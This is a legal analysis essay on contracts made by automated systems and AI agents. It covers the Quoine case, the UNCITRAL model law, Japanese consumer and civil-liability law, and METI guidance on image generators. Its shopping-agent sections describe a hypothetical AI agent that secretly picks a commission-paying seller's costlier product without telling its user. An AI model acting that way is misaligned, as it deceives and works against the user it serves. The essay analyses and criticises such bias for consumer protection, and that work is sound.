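At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, with strong encouragement from Pulsar, and returned the coins to their previous owners. B2C2 sued Quoine for breach of contract.

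### What the programmer knew

Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was irreversible. A separate risk statement on its website warned that Quoine might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court found that Quoine had not given users enough notice of this warning to make it part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to rely mainly on mistake, arguing that its contracts with B2C2 should not stand because Pulsar and Tomita had believed they were buying at something close to the market price. The judges assumed, without deciding, that an exchange could use its customers' mistake as a defence.

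Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows about the mistake. If the other party only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if it also finds unconscionable conduct, such as sharp practice. These requirements protect people who rely in good faith on what the other side appears to have agreed to.

The majority doubted that there had been the required kind of mistake, one about the terms of the contract. Both programs had worked exactly as programmed, and the buyers' orders were for ether at the best available price, which they got. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the majority saw this as a mistake about the circumstances of the contract.

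The judges then asked whether B2C2 had known of a mistake, assuming there was one. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake.

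The trial judge had found that he had not. Boonen included the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something very unusual happened. He thought a sale at 10 bitcoin was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. His email did not change the result, because he wrote it after the trades.

Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, legal scholars whose article Quoine sent to the court, had criticised this approach after the trial. They argued that a programmer can't know about a particular mistake that will happen months later, so anyone who trades through software might escape the law of mistake altogether. The majority replied that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. Someone who designs a program to exploit other traders' errors cannot keep the profits just because the errors come later. The same applies to someone who learns of an error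 while the program is running and leaves the program on to profit.

The majority also thought the parties had accepted the risk when they chose to trade this way. They could have bargained for a right to review trades before they became final, but they hadn't. This argument is strong when applied to professional traders, who know their programs will make contracts while they sleep and need to know whether those contracts stand before they trade again. It applied less well to Pulsar and Tomita, because the exchange's software had placed their orders without contacting them.

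### What a person would have noticed

Mance agreed that the programs had made no mistake about the terms, but thought the majority had left out the most important evidence. When two people agree on an absurd price, a court normally asks whether anything other than an error could explain it in that day's market. The majority looked instead at what Boonen had thought when he set the fallback price, long before the trades. This let B2C2 win because a price of 10 bitcoin might have had an innocent explanation in some imaginable market, even though it had none on 19 April.

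Mance would have allowed a court to set the contract aside if any reasonable trader, on learning of the trades and the state of the market, would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen's email made this easy to decide. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he did not accept that people who used them had agreed to be bound by an obvious breakdown.

The majority considered this test artificial because it involved imagining a human looking at a trade that the parties had deliberately left to machines. That is true, but contract law often relies on what a reasonable person would have understood, and the majority's own test includes what a programmer ought to have known. The more serious objection is that Mance's test makes contracts less certain. A price 250 times the market rate is plainly an error, but one at twice the market rate might be an error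 or just a bad deal, and traders would not know which until a court decided.

Mance limited this uncertainty by making the contract voidable instead of void, so a court could refuse to undo it if that would harm someone else. This was possible in *Quoine* because B2C2's software had sold just under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal, but nobody had argued that those sales prevented Quoine from undoing the trades.

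Quoine's carelessness did not decide the matter for Mance either. He pointed out that a mouse could have eaten through the cable and caused the same trades without anyone being at fault, and a court would still have to decide whether B2C2 could keep a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. On these facts, his answer seems better. B2C2 had done nothing wrong, but it had no good reason to expect 3,093 bitcoin for coins worth 12, and giving them back would not have deprived it of anything it had bargained for.

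### An agent whose behaviour nobody wrote out

The Singapore Court of Appeal based its test on the fact that both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Boonen could explain why his program offered ether at 10 bitcoin because he had typed in the number. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

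Suppose a seller's AI agent misreads a stock file and offers a laptop worth 300,000 yen for 3,000 yen. A small company has told its own agent to look for cheap laptops, and the agent orders forty. If the sale stands, the seller loses almost 12 million yen.

The majority's first objection might not apply here. Boonen's program worked as he intended, but the seller's agent got the price wrong, and price is a term of the contract. The seller would still have to show that the buyer knew about the mistake. The company that trained the AI model has never heard of either party. The provider that turned the model into a shopping agent did not write a rule about laptops, and the employee who asked for cheap ones had perhaps 200,000 yen in mind. None of them knew that the seller had made a mistake, and a seller might offer a low price on purpose. Under the majority's test, the buyer probably keeps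 the laptops.

The result would be different if the employee had found the offer and ordered the laptops personally. Singapore's courts had already refused to enforce sales by the online shop Digilandmall.com to buyers who knew its price was wrong. The majority's test would therefore leave buyers better off using an AI agent than shopping for themselves. Low and Mik feared something close to this, and the majority's reply to them does not help much when nobody designed the agent to exploit errors.

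The test still works in some cases. If the employee tells the agent to search for pricing errors, the employee knows what kind of mistake to expect and is trying to profit from it. A provider may also notice from its logs that its agents make most of their savings from faulty price lists, and do nothing. But a seller would need access to those instructions or logs to prove either case.

Mance's test does not depend on how the software works. A person who saw forty new laptops at 3,000 yen each would suspect an error whether the order came from a language model or a simple script. The test is less useful when there is no market price for comparison, such as when two agents negotiate a custom repair contract with an unusual guarantee. It also does not help with ordinary overspending. The seller of the 50,000-yen earphones would have noticed nothing odd, so the buyer would lose under either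 test.

### The UN model law

The United Nations has written rules that explicitly cover AI agents. Its trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting on 11 July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. A model law is a text for countries to copy or adapt, and it has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide that explains each article. The law applies to any computer system that can act without needing human review or intervention, whether or not its output is predictable.

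Under its rule on validity, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps that led to it, because it is written in computer code, or because its terms depend on changing data such as a market price. A court can still refuse for any other reason, such as a consumer protection rule.

Article 7 then determines whose act it was. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this, for example through the rules of a trading platform. If they have not, the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, and that person cannot disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL explains that this user should be the person with the strongest link to the act. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known what the system was doing.

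For a shopping agent, this will usually mean the user. The provider may control more of the settings, but the user wanted the goods and receives them. The rule gives much the same result as treating the agent as a tool, without requiring a theory of the user's intentions.

Article 8, which is optional, deals with unexpected acts. The other party cannot rely on an act of the system if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree to exclude this rule.

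Article 8 might have helped the buyers in *Quoine*, who could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. It is less clear whether B2C2 should have known this. UNCITRAL's test for this second condition is what a reasonable person in the same situation ought to have known. That sounds closer to Mance's approach, but B2C2's lawyers could answer that in their client's situation nobody was watching. B2C2 could also argue that everyone on the exchange had agreed to irreversible trades and so had excluded Article 8.

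UNCITRAL considered a general rule on how to establish a person's state of mind when a machine acts for them. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, which is similar to the Singapore majority's approach. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges because national laws and the possible situations vary so much. A country could therefore enact the whole model law, and its judges could still disagree over the question that divided the court in *Quoine*.

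Some also doubted whether to include Article 8 at all, because it could interfere with countries' existing rules on mistake and applies only to automated contracts. Someone whose software orders the wrong machine part may be able to use it, but someone who makes the same mistake by letter can't. UNCITRAL normally tries to avoid separate rules for people and machines.

The model law leaves most questions about compensation to national law. It does not settle whether a user can recover a loss from the provider, and attributing an act to someone does not in itself make them liable for damage. National rules on agency, mistake, consumer protection and evidence still apply. Any duties to disclose how a system works also apply, although UNCITRAL acknowledges that the parties may not have this information when a third party runs the system.

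Under Article 10, a business generally cannot excuse a breach of the law by pointing out that it used an automated system. Air Canada had tried a similar defence in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a British Columbia small-claims tribunal decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website said they could not claim it after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

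*Moffatt* concerned wrong information given by a chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can bind its owner to a contract. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts. But its reasoning would help a user whose booking agent wrongly reports a cancellation, since the provider could not blame the software for a statement made through its own service.

### Which countries have acted

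In May 2026, Mauritius published its *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems". That term comes from a 2005 UN convention, so the Act may draw more on the convention than on the newer model law.

The Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories, produced its own Model Law on Digital Trade in 2025. The law journal CILJ says it covers automated contracting. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes it as a way to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. Like the UN text, it has no legal force in a country until the national parliament acts on it. UNCITRAL's first model law on electronic commerce, from 1996, took decades to reach more than 100 jurisdictions.

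The UN text may change form. A note from UNCITRAL (2026) lists it among six texts on electronic commerce whose provisions the organisation is compiling. In July 2026, the commission decided on further work on automated contracting and on consolidating these texts, according to eTrade for all. A country can borrow the model law's ideas now, but one that wants to copy it word for word might reasonably wait for the result of this work.

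### What Japan could borrow

Japan could adopt the attribution rule without much difficulty. Doing so would settle the argument over whether an AI agent is a tool or something like a human representative, at least for deciding whose order it was.

Article 8 would add less, because Japan's law of mistake is already more generous than Singapore's. Under Article 95 of the Civil Code, a mistaken party can sometimes rescind even if the other side had no reason to notice the mistake. In the laptop example, the seller could argue that it never meant to offer a price of 3,000 yen. The buyer would reply that the seller was grossly negligent to let an unsupervised agent set prices. A seller found grossly negligent could still rescind if the buyer had known of the mistake or had missed it through gross negligence.

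The Singapore judges' disagreement would then matter in Japan too, because the buyer's only "knowledge" was in its software. The panel could recommend guidance that courts ask what a person in the buyer's position would have noticed on seeing the order, so that buyers don't gain an advantage by not looking.

For professional trading, clear platform rules would be better than either judicial test. An exchange could reserve the right to cancel, within an hour, any trade at more than, say, five times the market price. Traders would know the limit in advance and could plan around it. Quoine's risk statement included an early form of such a rule, but the company had not properly told its users about it.

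## A shopping agent that favours its sponsor

The buyer of the 50,000-yen earphones could see from the order confirmation that something had gone wrong. But an agent can also cost its user money while following every instruction, leaving no sign of a problem. Suppose a user asks for a rice cooker for at most 30,000 yen, and two models would suit the user equally well, one at 24,000 yen and one at 28,000. The seller of the more expensive model pays the agent's provider 5% of each sale. The agent buys that model, which earns the provider 1,400 yen. The user gets a good rice cooker within the budget and sees no reason to complain, but has paid 4,000 yen more than necessary.

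Emi Kato, of the consumer group Consumer Rights Japan, described a similar case to the Consumer Commission's AI panel in July 2026 (消費者委員会, *人工知能（AI）技術の利用と消費者問題に関する専門調査会（第6回）議事録*, 2026). A woman called Hanako gives a shopping agent in her bank's app a weekly grocery budget of 10,000 yen and names the brands and shops she prefers. One week the agent buys from a different, cheaper shop that pays the provider a small commission, which nobody has told Hanako about.

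Hanako paid less than usual, so if the groceries were just as good, she has no financial loss to claim. The Commission's panel may still see a harm. When the panel began work in February, the Commission's secretariat proposed treating interference with a consumer's autonomous decision as a harm in itself.

Kato had adapted the case from scenarios that consumer groups discuss internationally, and knew of no such complaints at Japan's consumer advice centres. The lack of known complaints is weak evidence that the problem isn't occurring. Kato had obtained short summaries of 50 complaints filed as related to AI, and classed 27 of them as having no clear connection to it. Kato also cited a survey in which only about 3% of consumers who were unhappy with a contract complained. Another member, Tanaka, added that people who lose a small amount after saying "yes" to an agent's last question tend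 to blame themselves.

### Whose side the agent is on

Akira Tokutsu, a professor of commercial law at Hitotsubashi University, discussed this conflict of interest with the Commission's panel on 5 November. 日本時事新聞's *「AI対AI」時代の消費者保護 AI事業者と利用者の利益相反を指摘 消費者委の専門調査会で得津教授* (2026) summarises Tokutsu's paper. Companies already write terms too long for anyone to read and design web pages that exploit haste and bias, and they increasingly use AI to do both. Consumers will respond with their own AI, which can read the terms and is harder to rush, leading to what Tokutsu called "AI vs AI".

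Tokutsu doubted that a consumer's AI agent would put shoppers on a more equal footing with sellers, as optimists expect. The agent will probably come from a very large technology company with advertisers to please, and its answers may favour them. Tokutsu had once asked a chatbot for the best caffeine-free tea to give as a present, and wondered afterwards whether the answer was just a hallucination, a plausible falsehood of the kind AI systems often produce. The anecdote doesn't prove bias, but it shows that a mistake can be hard to tell from a paid recommendation.

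Competition may not solve this either, because people start using agents once they trust them, whether or not the agents deserve it. Tokutsu thought good agents might earn people's trust and reduce the problem, but feared that people already trusted bad ones.

Agent i, a free Japanese service, shows where the pressure to favour a sponsor could come from. LY Corporation's *An AI that supports everyday life is now available* announced the service, which users can open with one tap from the messaging app LINE or from Yahoo! JAPAN. For shopping, it asks what the user needs, then suggests and compares products, but leaves the purchase to the user. Its intended functions also include bookings, purchases and help afterwards, according to *LINEヤフーの提供するAI Agentの概要と方針* by 葭沢 (2026), the executive in charge.

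The executive told the Commission's panel that Agent i ranks products by factors such as past purchases, clicks and reviews, and that LY does not favour companies that pay it. But LY was still testing advertising, subscriptions and referral commissions from sellers as ways to earn money from the service. The executive promised that none of these would affect the agent's answers, arguing that users would abandon an agent they couldn't trust and that advertisers would then leave too.

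This is a good reason to avoid bias that users can detect, but a much weaker one in the rice cooker case, where they detect nothing. LY also runs its own marketplace, Yahoo! Shopping, and Agent i compares products there with those on rival marketplaces, so a company in LY's position could gain from a biased ranking even without a sponsor.

### When a misled consumer can cancel

Under Article 4 of the Consumer Contract Act of 2000, a consumer can cancel a contract with a business if the business said something untrue about an important matter, such as the product's quality or price, and the consumer agreed because they believed it. The consumer can also cancel if the business described an advantage but, deliberately or through gross negligence, did not mention a related disadvantage.

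Suppose the agent tells the user that the 28,000-yen cooker is the cheapest that meets the conditions, and the user clicks "buy". The statement is false and probably important enough to allow cancellation under the Act, but the user bought the cooker from the seller, who said nothing. Article 5 extends the Act's cancellation rules to cases where a business has engaged someone else to mediate its contracts and that intermediary misled the consumer. A seller may well have engaged the agent's provider in this way if it pays the provider for each sale and the agent chooses the product and arranges the order, but probably not if it only bought advertising space.

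If the agent orders the cooker without telling the user anything first, the claim is weaker because there was no false statement for the user to believe. The rule about hidden disadvantages doesn't help much, because it also applies only when the business has told the consumer something, and the commission is a fact about the provider's income, not about the cooker. The Act therefore protects users better from an agent that gives advice than from one that buys unasked, which is the kind LY and its competitors are moving towards.

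The user could try to cancel the contract with the provider instead, since impartiality is arguably part of the quality of a shopping agent. But cancelling a free service brings no refund. The right to cancel also expires one year after the user can confirm the contract, which normally means one year after discovering the truth. In any case, it expires five years after the contract was made, even if the user never finds out.

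The Civil Code may help the user more if a court treats the provider as the user's agent in law. Under Article 107, an agent who acts within their authority but for their own or someone else's benefit is treated as having had no authority if the other party knew or should have known of that purpose. The seller of the more expensive cooker knows about the commission but may not know that it decided the choice, because many honest shops pay for referrals. An agreement to pay a higher rate for first place would be much stronger evidence that the seller knew.

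The user could also demand the 1,400 yen commission. Article 646 requires someone who handles business for another person to hand over money received in doing so, though it is debatable whether that includes a payment from a seller. The commission is less than the user lost, but to claim it the user would not have to prove what an impartial agent would have bought.

### Terms that put the risk on the user

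A provider's first line of defence is usually its terms of service. Article 8 of the Consumer Contract Act makes several common ones void:

- A term under which the provider accepts no liability at all for loss caused by its breach of contract, or decides for itself whether it is liable.
- A term that caps its liability even when it acted deliberately or with gross negligence.
- A term that caps its liability for ordinary carelessness without making clear that the cap stops there. Since June 2023, a vague phrase such as "to the extent permitted by law" has not been enough.

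If a provider secretly programs its agent to prefer paying sellers, no liability cap will protect it from a claim for the resulting loss, because it acted deliberately. If the preference arose by accident, for example because the ranking relies on clicks and big sellers get more of them, a properly written cap may still limit its liability.

Clause 2.5 of LY Corporation's common terms of use reads, "Users shall use the Services under their own responsibility." A service can have further terms, so this clause may not be the only one that matters for Agent i. Where it does apply, it probably gives the company little protection. If it means that LY never has to pay for its own mistakes, Article 8 makes it void, and if it only reminds users to be careful, it doesn't change LY's liability. The company's executive accepted more responsibility than the clause suggests when he spoke to the Commission's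 panel, agreeing that LY is responsible for the answers its agent generates and has some responsibility for information it quotes from other sites.

Other providers may prefer a term that makes the user responsible for every order the agent places. This does little more than confirm to the shop that the order is the user's, but it would also make the user pay for all the agent's errors, including those the provider caused. That amounts to a complete exclusion of the provider's liability, and a court should treat it as one. If the court does not, the term could still be void under Article 10, which covers terms that depart from the ordinary rules to the consumer's disadvantage and harm the consumer's interests one-sidedly and in bad faith.

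A cleverer provider would write that its agent "may take commissions into account when ranking products" instead of excluding liability. There would be no exclusion for Article 8 to strike out, because the provider never promised to be impartial. The user would have to rely on Article 10 and argue that, under the ordinary rules, anyone who buys on another's behalf must put that person's interests first. Guidance would help most on this term, since a provider can easily add it and hardly any user will read it.

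### Why compensation comes too late

Suppose the agent sells the more expensive rice cooker to 500,000 people. Each loses 4,000 yen, for a total of 2 billion yen, and the provider earns 700 million yen in commissions. If one buyer in a hundred finds out, sues and recovers the full loss, the provider pays 20 million yen and keeps 680 million. Even a perfect rule on compensation would barely affect its decision to take the commissions.

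Japan has a procedure for small losses like these. An approved consumer organisation can sue first to establish that a company is liable, but consumers must then join the case to collect their money. An injunction under the Consumer Contract Act is more useful here, because the organisation can use it to challenge a void term or a misleading sales practice before anyone has noticed a loss.

On 26 November the secretariat of the Commission's panel presented a draft outline of its report that starts from the same difficulty. According to 日本時事新聞, the secretariat wrote that AI's effects on decisions build up over time, that individuals can hardly defend themselves, and that the harm is hard to detect and to remedy later. It therefore wants safeguards in advance that do not depend on the victim recognising the harm. It also said that the benefits and the risks come from the same conversations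 with AI. An agent with information about its user's tastes can find the right rice cooker, and can also predict which one the user will accept without comparing prices.

The outline divides the work between government, independent research and evaluation bodies, businesses, and consumer organisations. Businesses would build consumer protection into their products from the design stage, though the five-page outline does not yet say what that involves. For a shopping agent, it could reasonably mean keeping commission rates out of the data used for ranking, recording why the agent chose each product, and letting an outside body test the results. The tester could send the agent a thousand requests for a rice cooker and check how often it picked a paying seller over an equally good, cheaper one. This would partly answer Tokutsu's question about how anyone could tell whether an AI is biased, and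 no one would have to be harmed first. However, the test could miss a bias that appears only after months of conversation with one user.

### Consumer groups with AI of their own

On 29 October, the law professors Joji Shishido, who now chairs the Digital Agency panel, and Kyoko Ishida of Waseda University had proposed giving consumer organisations a larger role. Both wanted these organisations to use AI to analyse complaints and to report what they found to the authorities, according to 日本時事新聞's *消費者団体にもAIを 苦情の分析や当局への通報を提案 消費者委の専門調査会で法学者2人* (2026).

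Ishida's main example was a project in which consumer groups in Spain, Italy and Belgium used AI to look for patterns in about 380,000 complaints. In Belgium, 57,000 complaints over three years led to 21 reports to the authorities, and the work contributed to a court order against some of Ryanair's online sales practices. Ishida argued that a report is of little use unless someone has to respond to it. In Britain, when an approved consumer body makes a "super-complaint", the regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days.

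Ishida would limit the AI to finding patterns and drafting, and have people check the results before publishing or reporting them, because a false alarm could damage an innocent company. The larger weakness of complaint analysis, which Ishida recognised, is that people who do not notice an influence will not report it. The European method should work well for a subscription that is hard to cancel, which annoys thousands of people in the same way, but badly for the rice cooker, because nobody would complain about it. For cases like that, consumer groups would do better to run the tests themselves. Kato had already asked for data from consumers' actual experience with AI, beyond what the advice centres collect.

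### What the providers say

新経済連盟 (2025), a Japanese business association, warned in comments on consumer policy that stricter rules might burden only honest domestic companies. Dishonest ones would ignore the rules, consumers would not reward the companies that complied, and the harm would continue. The comments were not about AI agents, but the concern easily extends to them, especially to foreign services. LY's executive said that a company that falls behind in this market may not survive, but accepted that it could not simply move faster without safeguards.

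This is a strong argument against requiring a licence for every shopping agent. It is a weaker argument against banning secret commissions, because a ban costs nothing to providers that don't take them. The ban would mainly cost services that depend on commissions and would have to charge users instead. A subscription at 500 yen a month costs 6,000 yen a year, more than the user lost on the rice cooker. Some people would sensibly choose the free agent, provided they knew how it earned its money.

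That makes disclosure an attractive remedy, and LY already does some of it. Agent i names the websites it takes information from, and lets users see and delete what it has stored about them. LY has also promised to present products neutrally and transparently. Disclosure works less well once an agent buys by itself, because nobody is looking at the screen. A notice in the terms of service would be close to useless. It would be much better to add a line to each order record, such as "The seller paid us 1,400 yen. A similar model was available for 24,000 yen." With that evidence, the user could return the cooker, change agents or make a claim.

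Providers also expect users to check the AI's output. LY tells users that its AI is sometimes wrong and that they should not accept everything it produces. That is fair for a fact they can look up, such as the width of a rice cooker, but to discover a biased choice they would have to repeat the whole search they gave to the agent. A duty to check would return that work to users, and LY found in its own research that about 80% of users had abandoned an online purchase because searching and comparing was too hard.

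LY's executive argued more convincingly that human salespeople also earn bonuses for selling particular products. An AI without such incentives might treat customers more fairly than a shop assistant does. But customers know that a shop assistant works for the shop. A provider that offers an agent as the user's own helper invites more trust, and should have to tell the user when somebody else is paying.

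### How the two panels divide the work

The Commission's panel is mainly concerned with how AI influences people before they buy, and who should prevent or detect improper influence. The Digital Agency panel starts from a loss and asks who must pay for it. In the rice cooker case, the first panel would consider whether the provider may take a secret commission and who should test its agent, while the second would consider whether the provider owes the user 4,000 yen and what records would prove it.

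The two panels' work overlaps. The Commission's outline includes a section on the possibilities and limits of existing civil law, which is the Digital Agency panel's main subject. Emiko Maruyama, who proposed that agents ask before they pay, is deputy chair of the Commission's panel and a member of the other, so each should know what the other is doing. Their timetables may differ, as the Commission's panel had announced no date for its final report by late November. A duty on providers to put the user's interests first would govern how companies design their agents and give users grounds to sue, so it would concern both panels, and either could easily leave it to the other.

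## An image generator that copies someone's work

The buyers of the earphones and the rice cooker chose to use an AI agent, so each could start from a contract, but someone whose face appears in an AI-made advertisement has no contract with anyone involved. The economy ministry's (経済産業省, or METI) guidance of 9 April 2026 deals mainly with harm to such third parties, under tort and product liability law. It leaves out losses that users suffer because an AI performed worse than agreed, since those depend on the contract, so it would not settle the earphones case.

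METI's English announcement, *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), attributes companies' hesitation about AI partly to a shortage of court rulings on liability. Tadashi Otsuka, a law professor at Waseda University, chaired METI's ten-member study group, which included Joji Shishido. The group held the last of its four meetings on 14 January 2026, and METI then took public comments for about a month.

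At the first meeting, a member objected to METI's comparison of the planned guidance with its e-commerce rules, whose Japanese title contains the word 準則. According to the minutes, the member said lawyers often use this word for norms that ought to be applied, while the group only meant to work out how existing concepts such as negligence fit AI. METI chose the word 手引き (guide or handbook) instead. The guidance interprets existing law without creating new rules, and judges are free to disagree with it.

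Judges may still find METI's guidance useful, because they have little else to rely on. But METI invented all seven of its cases and kept them simple. It did not consider open-source AI, or cases where the developer, the provider and the user are three separate companies. A website that charges customers to use somebody else's open-source image model falls outside the guidance for both reasons.

### Who makes the final judgement

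METI divides AI into two types according to how people use it. Assistive AI supports a human who makes the final judgement. Relied-on AI takes over some or all of that judgement, and nobody has to check every result. METI thinks most AI today is assistive.

Some systems can only be assistive. A route planner is one, because it does not do the driver's job of watching the road. The same is true of AI used in work where the law requires a human to decide, and of AI whose output might infringe somebody's rights unless a person checks it. Any other system counts as relied-on AI if it passes two tests, and as assistive if it fails either. It must offer a benefit that it could not offer if a person had to make each decision, such as handling more items than the staff could. It must also be at least as accurate and safe as an ordinary person doing the same work.

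People who use assistive AI owe the same care as if they had done the work without it. With relied-on AI, their duty is instead to set up and run the whole process properly.

In METI's simplest example, a delivery driver who is running late follows an AI's route down a bad road. A wheel goes off the edge and a customer's goods are damaged. An ordinary driver would have seen the danger and turned back, so the driver was probably negligent and the employer must pay. The company that supplied the route planner had explained that drivers must judge the roads for themselves, and is unlikely to be liable. METI relied on a 2018 ruling by the Fukushima District Court about a car that was scratched on a narrow road with overhanging trees. The court rejected the claim against the makers of the car's navigation system because they could not know the current state of every road, and the driver could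 see this one.

METI applies the same reasoning to all assistive AI. When a human makes the final decision, courts normally treat that decision as the cause of the harm. A developer or provider can still be liable for failing to explain what the system cannot do or, more rarely, for leaving out a safeguard against a risk that users cannot easily foresee or control.

### The dispute over the names

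METI added the relied-on type after a member argued at the first meeting that strict human rechecking of very accurate AI would stop people from adopting it. The secretariat wrote in its slides for the next meeting that users who carry all the responsibility may see no reason to use AI.

The draft called this type 判断尊重型, roughly "judgement-respecting". According to the minutes of the January meeting, several members disliked the name. One feared that readers would think they had a duty to respect the AI's judgement. Another thought it sounded as if the AI were respecting someone else's judgement. Members suggested alternatives including "autonomous", "substitute" and "reliance".

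The fear of a duty to defer had some basis. If users had to follow a system that was usually right, overruling it could itself be negligent. According to METI's *第 2 回 AI 利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the October meeting, a member had mentioned a lawsuit abroad over a doctor who rejected an AI's correct diagnosis and so delayed the patient's treatment. Members also stressed that relying on AI changes what the user must be careful about but does not lower the standard of care.

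METI's final name, 依拠／代替型, describes AI that people rely on or substitute for their own judgement, without implying that they should. The official English version, "Dependable/Substitute AI", is less well chosen because "dependable" sounds like praise for the product. Nobuto Shirane and Tatsushi Yasuda, lawyers who summarised the guidance in June 2026, translated the name as "Reliance/Substitutive-Type AI", which is closer to the Japanese.

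### A face that attracts customers

In METI's case, an image generator copies a person's face, though the same tool could copy a drawing or a photograph. Company F develops the generator and offers it as a service. G, a clothing firm, uses a picture it generated with the service in an advertisement, and the person in the picture closely resembles V, an entertainer known throughout Japan.

V has a publicity right, the exclusive right to use V's name or likeness to attract customers. The Supreme Court recognised this right in 2012 and gave three examples of infringement: selling a likeness as something to look at, putting it on goods to make them stand out, and using it in advertising. Other uses can infringe, but only if their sole purpose is to exploit the person's appeal to customers.

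METI thinks the picture F's generator makes for the advertisement can count as V's likeness, even though it is not a photograph, if people who know V would easily recognise the face. It took this test from a 2005 case in which a rock singer sued over a drawing on a pachinko machine. The Tokyo District Court found some resemblance, but not enough for people who knew the singer to identify them easily.

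METI classifies the generator as assistive AI because a person decides what to do with each picture and someone needs to check that publishing it would not infringe another person's rights.

### The firm does not notice the likeness

In the first variant, an employee of G chooses the picture without noticing whom it resembles. G had a duty to check, within reason, whether the advertisement would infringe anyone's publicity right. Since V is famous across the country, even a simple check would probably have revealed the resemblance, so METI expects a court to find negligence. The employee is liable, as is G as the employer.

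F is unlikely to share the liability. V would have to show that F had helped G commit a tort, and Japanese courts have generally accepted such claims only when the main wrongdoer acted intentionally.

METI says courts judge whether a firm used a likeness with the sole aim of exploiting it mainly from external facts, namely how close the likeness is and how prominently the firm used it. A firm can therefore be found to have that aim even if it never noticed the likeness. METI acknowledges the opposing view, that a user who did not know about the likeness had no such aim. METI's view is better for victims, because otherwise a firm could avoid liability by taking no interest in who appeared in its advertisements.

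Courts often base compensation on what a licence would have cost, according to the Ministry of Justice. If V, a celebrity, would have charged 5 million yen for the campaign, G can expect to pay about that much, even though it never meant to hire V. G might try to recover the money from F under their contract, but F's terms may well have prohibited commercial use.

### The firm notices and publishes anyway

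In the second variant, G's employee recognises V and uses the picture because it will help sell clothes. The infringement is intentional, so V does not need to prove carelessness, and the employee and G must pay.

V might now have a claim against F too, for negligently making the infringement easier. METI compared F with a company that leased karaoke machines to bars. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that, before delivering a machine, the company should have confirmed that the bar had obtained or applied for a music licence. Bars often had no licence, and playing music without one was a crime. The company profited from the leases and could easily have checked whether a bar had a licence or had applied for one.

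Members of the study group doubted that the comparison fitted. A karaoke machine in an unlicensed bar will almost certainly be used to infringe copyright, but people use image generators for many lawful purposes. Infringing a publicity right is also not a crime. METI therefore decided that F does not have to vet its customers. F must warn them and, if warnings are not enough, take reasonable steps in the design.

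F had taken several such steps. It trained the generator on about a billion images, so that no single picture had much influence. It rewrote the captions in general terms, which makes the model less likely to connect a face with a name. It also trained the model on compressed versions of the images that kept only their important features. No other user had produced a likeness of V, so METI concluded that F was not liable.

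The result could change if certain prompts reliably produced V's face, if many users had run into the same kind of trouble (a condition added in METI's summary slides), or if V complained and F carried on as before. A celebrity who finds one lookalike therefore has reason to write to the provider at once, even without intending to sue over that picture. If F then became liable for a later infringement, V could claim the full amount from either F or G, which would help if G had gone out of business.

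A person may also become famous after the developer has trained the model. In the October minutes, Otsuka said that courts should judge negligence at each point in time, and that a developer with a duty to update its product might be at fault for failing to do so. That approach suits an online service, but it is harder to apply to a program that customers bought once and run on their own computers, because the developer may have no way to change it.

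### The seller advertises celebrity likenesses

In the third variant, F deliberately builds a generator that often produces celebrities' likenesses and sells it for making pictures of them in different settings. F's duty here is not to use other people's likenesses commercially without permission. METI thought that selling such a product might infringe the publicity right, whatever the customers did with it. F would then have to compensate the celebrities. METI also noted the counterargument that F sells only software, and each likeness first appears on a customer's computer.

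Four months later, a Ministry of Justice expert panel took a firmer position. It concluded that charging for such a generator and advertising how easily it produces likenesses does infringe the right. A celebrity could ask a court to stop the sales, and F might be jointly liable for damages with any customer who used a picture unlawfully. *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the ministry wants lawyers, rights holders and businesses to use the panel's report as guidelines. Like METI's guidance, the report is an interpretation that courts can reject.

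The Ministry of Justice has the better argument. Customers who keep the pictures to themselves do not infringe the publicity right, so if only customers could infringe it, F could use V's face to sell 10,000 copies and V might have no claim against anyone.

### Checking for a likeness to something unfamiliar

Unlike the delivery driver, who can see that a road is too narrow, G's staff cannot compare a picture with every face that the law protects. METI accepts that this is generally difficult and asks them only for a reasonable check.

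This works better than one might expect for famous faces, because the publicity right itself depends on fame. If a face is famous enough to sell clothes all over Japan, somebody in the office will probably recognise it.

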